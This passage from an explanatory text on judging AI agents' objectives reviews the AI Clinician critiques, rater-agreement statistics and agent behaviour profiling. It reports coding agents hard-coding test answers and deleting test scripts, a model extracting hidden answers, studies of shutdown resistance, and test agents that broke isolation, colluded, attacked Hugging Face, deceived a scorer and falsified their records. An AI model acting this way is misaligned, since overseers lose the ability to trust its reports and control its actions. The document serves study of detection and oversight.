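In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) reproduced the AI Clinician with the published code and used medical judgement to look for faults. They selected states where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and patients whose predicted outcomes were much better than their actual ones, rather than reviewing patients at random. They then simulated what the model predicted would happen and compared this with the patients' medical notes.

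One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor. In the training data, 148 of the 161 patients given the doctors' usual treatment survived, as did all 6 given the treatment the policy recommended. The model therefore estimated survival at 92% for the usual treatment and 100% for the aggressive one. But if the true survival rate were 92% under both, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived, so their survival is practically no evidence for the aggressive treatment.

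Ji and colleagues found the same pattern among the 100 states where doctors had chosen the policy's recommendation least often. Across those states, each recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 cases, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' usual choice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 99 of the states, but the policy recommended them in 87.

In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the developers wrote that the AI Clinician doesn't suggest decisions that doctors almost never make. They showed that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had made the recommended choice more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, doctors had made it 5% of the time or less. The 100 states that Ji and colleagues examined account for 26.2% of transitions in the training data.

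Doctors would also recognise many of the simulated discharges as implausible, because patients normally come off vasopressors before they leave intensive care. In the training data, 4.9% of surviving patients were still on vasopressors when they left, compared with 52.8% in the simulations. The coarse time intervals and the way the data treats long stays may be partly responsible. The records stop after 20 intervals, and the model treats the last one as the end of the stay even if the patient remains in intensive care. It therefore learns that a patient in a critical condition may suddenly be discharged.

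The developers had checked the length of simulated stays and found an average of 14.51 intervals, close to the 14.42 in the data. Ji and colleagues compared the whole distribution and found a difference that the averages did not show. Most stays in the data were of medium length, whereas short stays were much more common in the simulations.

Most of these faults are closer to capability failures and are not evidence of a wrong objective. The policy's objective is survival, which most patients want, but it relies on a poor model of what the treatments do. A second patient, who had advanced lung cancer, may be an exception. After the recorded period, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. The model predicted survival in every simulation, which was not credible, but Ji and colleagues also point out that his doctors may already have been aiming at comfort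 while the policy's objective was still survival.

### Agreed hazards and independent outcomes

Another approach is to test the policy only on decisions that experts agree are dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four such hazards, including giving little or no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure. Three of the AI Clinician's developers took part. The policy made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of the scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth.

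In the records, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid for 53.7% of blood pressure readings below 55 mm Hg. But the patients they left untreated tended to be less ill in other ways, so some of these decisions may have been reasonable.

The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 data points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original policy would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. The retrained policy was safer by the experts' definition, but that definition was also part of its reward. This kind of test can't evaluate the AI Clinician's more interesting departures from practice, such as giving low doses of vasopressors to more patients, because experts don't agree that these are dangerous.

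The same study reports estimated values of 0 for the doctors and 99.5 for the original policy. If survival and death still earn 100 and −100, a value of 0 means that half of the doctors' patients died, and 99.5 means that at most 1 in 400 of the policy's patients would die. Actual mortality in the data was about 22%, so the values are hard to take literally.

To decide whether the agent or the experts are right, researchers need a measure of the outcome that depends on neither. This rules out the agent's estimate of its reward and any score for how closely it follows the experts. Researchers also need to know what would have happened under the other choice. Go meets both conditions, because the rules determine the winner and the players can return to the same position. A patient's survival after 90 days is also an independent measure, but a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient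 differently. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the effect of a treatment on an individual patient with sepsis is largely unknowable, even where its average effect is substantial.

Researchers can estimate the average effect of the recommendations with a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients' doctors see them. *Precision medicine in sepsis* calls for such comparisons, but they are expensive. A trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. Such a trial also measures only survival, which is the wrong outcome for a patient who has chosen comfort care.

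Until such results exist, an expert's objection can still be useful evidence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients and found them better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions to make. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who saw less prescriptive advice did worse, choosing the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. The physicians were therefore good at rejecting bad advice, at least where much of it was bad. In ordinary cases, where the system outperformed doctors, the same readiness to overrule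 it might do harm.

### Choosing what experts see

Experts can't watch every episode, and most of what they would see is routine. In 2018, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues proposed in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that people should see the situations in which the agent considers its choice of action especially important. One definition treats a state s as critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

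where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of future reward after action a, both terms range over all available actions, and t is a threshold. In a corridor, the agent loses little by hesitating, so the difference is small. At a junction where one way leads to the goal and the others to a trap, the difference is large. In their user studies, seeing a policy's critical states helped people decide whether to deploy it and when to take over from it.

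Selecting critical states from the agent's own estimates is a weakness if the agent has the wrong goal. If a mouse values only the corner, its estimates will not mark a junction that leads to the cheese as important unless the choice there also affects whether it reaches the corner. In CoinRun, the presence of the coin did not discernibly change the critic's estimates. Critical states chosen from those estimates might therefore leave out the moment a person most needs to see, when the agent runs past the coin.

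*"I Don't Think So"* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) describes a method for comparing two agents by showing people where they disagree. One agent plays while the program checks which action the other would choose in each state. Where the actions differ, the program lets each agent continue for a few steps and records both. It then ranks these pairs of clips by how much the results differ in value and shows people the highest-ranked pairs. In user studies, people were better at identifying the superior agent with these summaries than with separate summaries of each agent.

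If one of the two agents is a trusted policy that fetches the cheese, a summary of their disagreements should include the junction where the other mouse turns towards the corner. A person can then compare the two continuations and judge which is better. The distance between the two policies doesn't show this. The person could still reject a choice like AlphaGo's move 37, whose benefit becomes clear only long after the clip ends.

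### Testing the objective itself

Experts can also examine an agent's objective with questions chosen for that purpose. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider and colleagues studied how to build a kind of driving test for agents. The test should use as few questions as possible, and an agent should pass only if it acts well by the human's standards.

Suppose the storeroom robot loses 1 point for each step and w points for crossing a wet patch, and the designers want to know whether w is acceptable. They would accept a detour of 5 extra steps to keep the robot dry but not one of 20. Two questions test this:

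- Would the robot take a 5-step detour to avoid the patch? If so, w is above 5.
- Would it take a 20-step detour? If not, w is below 20.

A third question about a 3-step detour would be redundant, because any robot that passes the first question would also take the shorter detour. But a question about an 18-step detour, the length of the robot's original one, would distinguish between some robots that pass the test so far. For example, a robot with w = 19 would take that detour and one with w = 10 would not.

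Brown and colleagues generalise this to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Each correct answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the test is complete when every remaining combination produces behaviour optimal for the human. Under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. The exact guarantees assume a rational agent. Brown and colleagues also consider heuristic tests, including one based on critical states, for cases where the human can observe only the agent's actions.

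The guarantee holds only if the list of features includes everything the robot is rewarded for. If the robot also earns a bonus for passing floor markers, and the test had no markers, it could pass the test and still go round by the far wall when markers are present. Inverse planning has the same difficulty when a candidate goal is missing.

Knox and colleagues test the reward function in autonomous driving instead of the agent. One of their sanity checks compares the reward function's ranking of whole trajectories with people's ranking. Most people would prefer a car that reaches its destination to one that stays parked, and a parked car to one that crashes. If the reward function gives a higher total to crashing than to staying parked, it is faulty, and designers can discover this before training an agent.

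A correct ranking is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. The ranking is right, but if a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash, driving is worth more than staying parked whenever

10p − 50(1 − p) > 0,

or p > 83%. The reward therefore favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. When Knox and colleagues did this kind of calculation for published reward functions, even the most cautious one approved of driving that crashed far more often than they estimated drunk teenagers do.

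Unlike watching the car, this check separates a faulty reward from other causes of bad driving. It doesn't detect goal misgeneralization, because in that case the reward is already correct.

### Measuring agreement between experts

All these methods assume that experts can recognise a good outcome, and sometimes they can. In the experiment on AI advice for sepsis in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who tested six simulated cases beforehand showed 93% agreement with the researchers' ratings of recommendations as safe or unsafe. But researchers tend to choose clear cases for such experiments. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* explains that its unsafe recommendations were meant to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and acknowledges the objection that sepsis treatment has no ground truth.

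A raw percentage also overstates agreement, because raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters each flag 21 of 100 episodes as misaligned. They both flag 18 episodes, and each flags another 3 alone, so they agree on 94. If they flagged episodes independently at the same rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.21² + 0.79², or 66.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668), or 0.82.

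When misaligned episodes are rare, two raters can agree on most episodes but disagree almost completely about which ones are misaligned. If each rater flags only 4 of 100 episodes and they still agree on 94, they have just one flagged episode in common. Chance agreement is now 92.3%, and kappa is only 0.22.

Shihab and colleagues report a kappa of 0.847 for their 2,156 labelled episodes, which is usually considered very good. If that kappa is for a yes-or-no label and each rater found hacking in 21.3% of episodes, two raters would still disagree on about 5.1% of them, or 110 episodes. That is more than the roughly 86 episodes labelled as objective misalignment. The disputed episodes may not be the ones with that label, but an unusual detour seems more open to dispute than a program that overwrites its own reward.

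Cohen's kappa is a statistic for two raters, and the study had three. Whenever three raters don't all give the same yes-or-no answer, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of disputed episodes is 1.5 times the average rate of disagreement between pairs. If 0.847 is the average kappa over the three pairs, that share is about 7.7%, or about 166 episodes. If the majority decided, one expert was outvoted in each of these episodes. The 2025 text doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the 0.847 or resolved disagreements.

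Publishing the individual votes would let designers measure a detector's precision separately on unanimous and disputed episodes. A false alarm is probably a real error if all three experts considered the episode harmless, but it may not be if they split two to one. If the disputes concern what the agent was supposed to do, more raters won't resolve them, and the designers have to state the objective more clearly.

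High agreement doesn't show that the experts are right, either. Three Go professionals might well have agreed that move 37 was a mistake.

### Disagreement between learned judges

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers use disagreement between reward models instead. They train several models to predict human preferences and score the same answer with each. When the scores differ widely, the answer may be unlike anything in the training data, and the scores are less trustworthy.

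In the 2026 version of their study, Shihab and colleagues compared this method with their stress test on 1,200 language-model outputs. Three people labelled each output. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, which can handle more than two raters, was between 0.78 and 0.81 for the four tasks.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer length only | 0.534 |
| Disagreement between reward models | 0.687 |
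| Tracking the correlation between judge and human scores | 0.694 |
| Judge hardened against exploits | 0.700 |
| Framework with the stress test | 0.734 |

Disagreement between reward models did much better than answer length, but slightly worse than tracking how well the judge's scores matched human scores. The framework's lead of 0.047 is modest. Only about 205 outputs (about 17%) involved gaming, so the margin of error for recall alone is about ±6 percentage points.

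Reward models trained on similar data can also share a bias. If they all score long answers higher, they will all give a padded answer a high score, and the method will miss the problem. It may instead flag an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind because the models' scores for it differ.

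## Observing language-model agents at work

A language model becomes an agent when a program, often called a scaffold, passes the model's commands to software tools and returns the results. Such an agent might search a codebase, open a file, edit it, run the tests and then report to a user. Its actions are commands and messages that rarely repeat exactly. A detector that counts sequences of three consecutive actions, as Shihab and colleagues' does, would therefore find that almost every sequence is new.

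Normal behaviour also depends heavily on the job. Opening configuration files is normal for an agent checking a server's settings but odd for one correcting a spelling mistake. However, unlike a mouse in a maze, a language-model agent usually writes out some reasoning before it acts. It can state its purpose outright there, although the reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

### From transcripts to behaviour profiles

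To compare runs, observers must first decide which steps count as the same behaviour. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the company Rival that sorts every step of every run into a category. It can do this by matching text such as tool names and error messages, by grouping steps with similar embeddings (numerical summaries), or by having a small decision model choose from a list of described categories.

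Dar tried the system on four agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All four examined the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. An agent had up to 20 steps to read files and search the code before deciding whether a warning indicated a real vulnerability or was a false alarm. This produced 10,515 runs of about eight steps each. One set of categories, based on text patterns alone, covered 29 behaviours, such as reading the flagged code, tracing where data comes from and recovering from an error.

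A run's behaviour profile is a count of how often each behaviour occurs in it. Dar compares two profiles p and q by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ pᵢqᵢ / ( √Σpᵢ² · √Σqᵢ² )

Suppose there are only three behaviours: reading, searching and tracing data. A profile counts how often an agent does each, regardless of order. An agent that reads three times and searches once has the profile (3, 1, 0). Its similarity to an agent with the profile (1, 3, 0) is 6/10, or 0.6, and its similarity to one with the profile (0, 1, 3) is 0.1.

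Runs by two different models on the same finding had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for runs by one model on two different findings and 0.23 for unrelated runs. Sharing a finding therefore raises similarity by 0.35 over unrelated runs, while sharing a model raises it by only 0.06.

### A separate baseline for each task

These figures are a strong reason to set the baseline for normal behaviour task by task, by comparing each run with other agents' runs on the same finding. Comparing each run with the average of all runs will mostly flag unusual tasks, because a run on a strange finding will look anomalous even if all four agents handled that finding in the same way.

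This requires several runs of each task. A benchmark provides them, but an agent at work often does a job only once. Observers can repeat the job with other models or group similar jobs, though grouping requires them to decide which jobs are similar enough.

Even a baseline for each task will miss many errors. When two models reached opposite verdicts on a finding, their profiles were only 0.022 less similar than those of models that agreed (95% interval 0.009 to 0.034). In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one called the finding a vulnerability and the other called it a false alarm. Both models' steps looked normal, and the mistake was in the conclusion one of them drew.

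Agents can also all make the same mistake, and an observer who treats the majority's behaviour as correct will then miss it. All four agents misjudged 574 of the findings. Independent errors would have produced about 120 such cases. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single repository whose code looks exploitable, and Dar suspects that some of the benchmark's labels there are wrong. Excluding that repository leaves 309 shared errors, compared with an expected 65 or so.

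Dar also measured how well an agent's earlier behaviours predict its next one. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, like narrowing 18 equally likely options to 10. Also knowing the behaviour before that reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits, so for these agents, analysing runs of three behaviours would hardly improve on analysing pairs.

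### Which runs to read

Dar looked for the runs that were least likely given each agent's usual transitions. Most of these runs were correct. The agents had looked in unusual places, such as test files and templates, and rightly dismissed the finding because the code wasn't used in production. Dar concludes that outliers help people choose which runs to read, but aren't necessarily failures.

Runs that reached the 20-step limit contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where a symbol was defined. This suggested that the lookup tool was poor and that it, rather than the model, needed fixing. In other unusual runs, the agent gave its verdict straight after a failed search. Three of the models called fewer findings vulnerable in these runs, and the reduction came entirely from false alarms, so they seem to have treated the empty result as evidence. Gemini 3 Pro made no such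 adjustment, even when the search had failed because of its own malformed command.

Common behaviour can matter as much as rare behaviour. In one case from Rival's own use, a category of steps showed that agents were repeatedly investigating things outside the limits a user had set. Each run completed its task, so the outcomes did not reveal this. In another case, many runs inefficiently worked out the same unchanging fact from scratch. A detector that looks for rare behaviour might have learned to treat both as normal.

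The cases from Rival are a company's anecdotes about its own product, and Dar doesn't report how many categories were uninteresting. The similarity figures come from one benchmark with short runs. The task probably matters at least as much in more varied work, but the exact numbers are likely to differ.

### Catching agents that cheat on tests

Profiles describe what an agent did without judging it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead compared three detectors of cheating on programming tests. The researchers gave agents 154 difficult contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases and a script that ran them. It could read and change all of these. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

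Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because the tests either rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table shows what three commercial coding agents did on the other 145. Codex used GPT-5, Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Behaviour | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
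| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Wrote answers to known tests into the code | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a heuristic that doesn't solve the problem in general | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic might, for example, solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, though they accept that it could be an honest best effort. Counting heuristics as misaligned raises Claude Code's rate of bad behaviour from 2.1% to 22.8%.

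On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex wrote known answers into its code four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. These agents cheated far more often when honest solutions could not reliably pass, which is another reason to set separate baselines for different tasks.

The first detector flags a solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Of the 14 solutions it flagged, a review found that seven were reward hacking, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. The published percentages imply that there were also 14 cases of reward hacking in total, so the detector caught half of them. Of the seven it missed, three failed even the visible tests because the agent had hard-coded only some of the answers, and four passed all the visible and hidden tests.

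The second detector flags any change to the test files. It flagged only Gemini CLI, which edited the test script once and deleted it five or six times (the paper gives both numbers). Each deletion came after a correct solution had passed, and Gabor and colleagues think the agent had learned to clean up temporary files. They count the edit as reward hacking because it removed a time limit, but the final solution also passed the original script. None of these changes let a wrong solution pass, and the detector could not detect the 13 cases in which an agent cheated by writing answers into its own code.

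The third detector is a language model that reads the problem and the final code. GPT-5 judged the 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. It flagged 12, nine of them correctly, and missed two cases, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 82%. The paper reports 12 true cases, but these figures and its tables of rates imply 11. Four of the five errors were on ambiguous problems. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge doesn't see the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake.

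The judge clearly did best, but the comparison probably makes all three methods look better than they are. People reviewed only 27 solutions, nearly all of which a detector had flagged, and spot-checked some others, so a cheating solution that every detector missed would usually be counted as honest.

Contest problems are also short and self-contained. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs on more complex tasks. When GPT-5 judged those runs, it wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones, compared with 1% in EvilGenie. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 cases and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs.

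### How the treatment of cheating changes a measurement

Classifying a run as cheating can also change what people believe about an agent's abilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

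| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate puts the model's time horizon above 20 hours.

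The real estimate is especially sensitive because there are so few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors, mainly on the basis of other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

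Each of the three treatments has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating but found a quicker way. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a pass, which may be what matters to someone worried about misuse but not to someone who needs working software. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Errors in detecting the cheating also affect the estimate.

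METR also draws a reassuring conclusion from the misbehaviour. If OpenAI's monitoring catches overt cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Both inferences are reasonable, but together they mean that the rate of detected misbehaviour alone can't show whether a model's objectives are improving. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

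### What written reasoning adds

An agent's reasoning can reveal a different objective even when its public behaviour doesn't. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, tested this with Werewolf, a party game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day everyone talks and votes to expel someone. Among the villagers, the Seer can check another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect a player.

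The researchers had language models play all the roles and varied one player's objective, which was to help its team win, to survive whatever happened to its team, or to make its team lose. They played 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. They converted the players' private reasoning into embeddings and used an algorithm to group these by similarity, without giving it the objectives. The groups largely matched the objectives. The main exception was the werewolf, because a werewolf whose objective is to survive also needs its team to win. The players' public statements revealed much less about their objectives.

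Some of the players' actions did reveal their objectives. A Doctor played by the model Qwen 3.5 protected itself 5.7% of the time when it was helping its team, compared with 38.0% when it was trying only to survive. But the baseline differed between models. A helpful Doctor played by Gemma 4 protected itself 15.3% of the time, close to the 17.1% of a Qwen Doctor that was trying to make its team lose, so a single threshold for all models would not have separated the two.

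The reasoning may have been so revealing because the researchers had put the objective in the player's instructions, so the player could repeat it. A model that has picked up a wrong goal in training has no such instruction to repeat. Reasoning can also leave out what matters. When Dar used a decision model to examine 1,200 of the security runs, the reasoning 60% of the way through favoured neither verdict in 49% of Claude's runs and 83% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

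### What a claim about motives requires

Researchers disagree about how much evidence they need to attribute a goal to a language model. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that the conclusions of many studies of deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour go beyond their evidence. They distinguish three levels of evidence. The examples in the table concern an imaginary agent that edits its tests.

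| Level | What it supports | Example of a claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the model does | It edits the tests in 5% of runs in this setting | A clear definition and a stated way of measuring it |
| Functional | What the behaviour leads to | Its edits regularly cause teams to release faulty software | The same effect across different prompts, users and settings |
| Causal-mechanistic | Why it happens | It edits the tests because it is after a pass, not working code | Interventions, and tests of other explanations |

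A study does not have to work through the levels in order. Researchers could establish the cause of a behaviour before anyone knows whether the behaviour does harm. The complaint is that studies describe a motive, which is a third-level claim, when they have only measured behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues list several processes that can produce the same suspicious output. The model may be following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded, such as "finish the task", or pursuing a goal of its own. This is the familiar problem that different goals and planners can explain the same behaviour, with role-play as another possible explanation.

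Some measurements of misalignment are fragile. In one experiment, researchers rated the same set of model answers while changing only the judging model and whether answers exactly on the threshold counted. The share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The same researchers also trained a small model on harmless text about unpopular aesthetic tastes, and a judge still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A study that finds 6% after training a model on harmful material may therefore have found little more than the effect of unusual training.

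### Self-preservation or confusion

Resistance to shutdown shows why these distinctions matter. Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on tasks, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task, according to a summary by Gupta and colleagues.

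The explanations make different predictions, so experiments can separate them, much as the passable wall did in CoinRun:

| Explanation | Instructions state that shutdown takes priority | Shutdown comes after the task is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Still resists | Still resists |
| Confusion about the instructions | Stops resisting | Stops resisting |
| Strong drive to finish the task | May still resist | Stops resisting |

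If a clear instruction stops a model from resisting shutdown, confusion becomes a much more likely explanation for the resistance. This wouldn't completely rule out self-preservation, since a firm instruction could outweigh a weak preference for staying on. The result would still be reassuring about how the model behaves under clear instructions. The two explanations also call for different remedies, because clearer wording fixes confusion but would only hide a preference that reappears when the wording is vague.

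### The case for inferring goals anyway

One objection Gupta and colleagues discuss is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, and that industries such as tobacco used calls for more evidence to delay regulation long after the harm was apparent. They reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting, but they oppose presenting uncertain evidence as settled. This reply seems right, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between rigour and caution.

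A harder objection is that goal-directedness may not be specifically human. Optimisation could produce it in machines as it did in animals, in which case calling the idea anthropomorphic assumes the answer. Inferring goals also has a practical advantage, because a correctly inferred goal predicts what an agent will do in other settings, which a rate of misbehaviour in one setting doesn't. Gupta and colleagues accept that researchers can use words such as "deception" if they define them for each study, but a definition alone doesn't allow such predictions.

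Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) infer agents' goals in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, a study of teams of language-model agents with different roles, such as solving a problem and checking the solution. In their account, an agent often fails because it acts on a generic objective from its training instead of the one its role requires. They tested this by giving agents feedback on which earlier actions had helped or harmed the task. With feedback from a small model trained for the purpose, a team based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 10.5% to 35.6% on a data-analysis benchmark and from 26.7% to 46.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a misspecified objective rather than a lack of capability.

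The intervention makes this better evidence than observation alone, and a small model is unlikely to have supplied mathematical skill that the larger one lacked. However, feedback can also help an agent that already had the right objective, by pointing out a mistake it had overlooked or supplying information it hadn't received from another agent. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare feedback that only restates the agent's role with feedback that only points out factual errors. If restating the role helps as much as the full feedback, the case for a wrong objective is much stronger.

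### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in which they were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators concluded that the agents did this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks.

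They based this conclusion on several kinds of evidence from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, so stealing them would have gained little. Many were confident that their own task was impossible to solve as intended. The attack also grew out of an existing joint effort to deceive the scorer, and agents discussed that purpose in their reasoning and messages.

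The agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they didn't simply submit them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented this check. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked, and assumed that the agents did too, would have found their behaviour senseless, since they already had what they needed to pass. To infer the goal, the investigators also had to know what the agents believed, which they learned from the agents' written reasoning. In a simple maze, the observer can usually assume that the agent sees the walls as they are.

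Many agents proposed altering the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, although such changes could suggest that the agents were hiding from their human overseers.

One of the investigators also discussed the case on a personal blog, Planned Obsolescence. When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the piece, a reader there suggested a simpler explanation. The system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This fits most of the evidence, but it fits less well with the agents that volunteered for experiments to inform the others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own run. METR attributes some of the cooperation to a general tendency to help peers. But other agents often recruited the volunteers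 from among those with little left to lose, and pressured them. The volunteers may also have treated these requests as instructions, since a researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in some settings. The evidence doesn't clearly favour one of these motives over the others.

METR describes other weaknesses in the investigation. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. These assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were analysing, so their summaries may be too charitable. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had partly falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out more convincing ones.

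By Gupta and colleagues' standards, the report provides strong behavioural evidence and a well-supported hypothesis about motive, but does not demonstrate a cause. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so they couldn't change one condition at a time, for example by giving the agents only solvable tasks or telling them exactly how the scorer worked. METR has called for fuller investigations that also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR estimates that one such investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.
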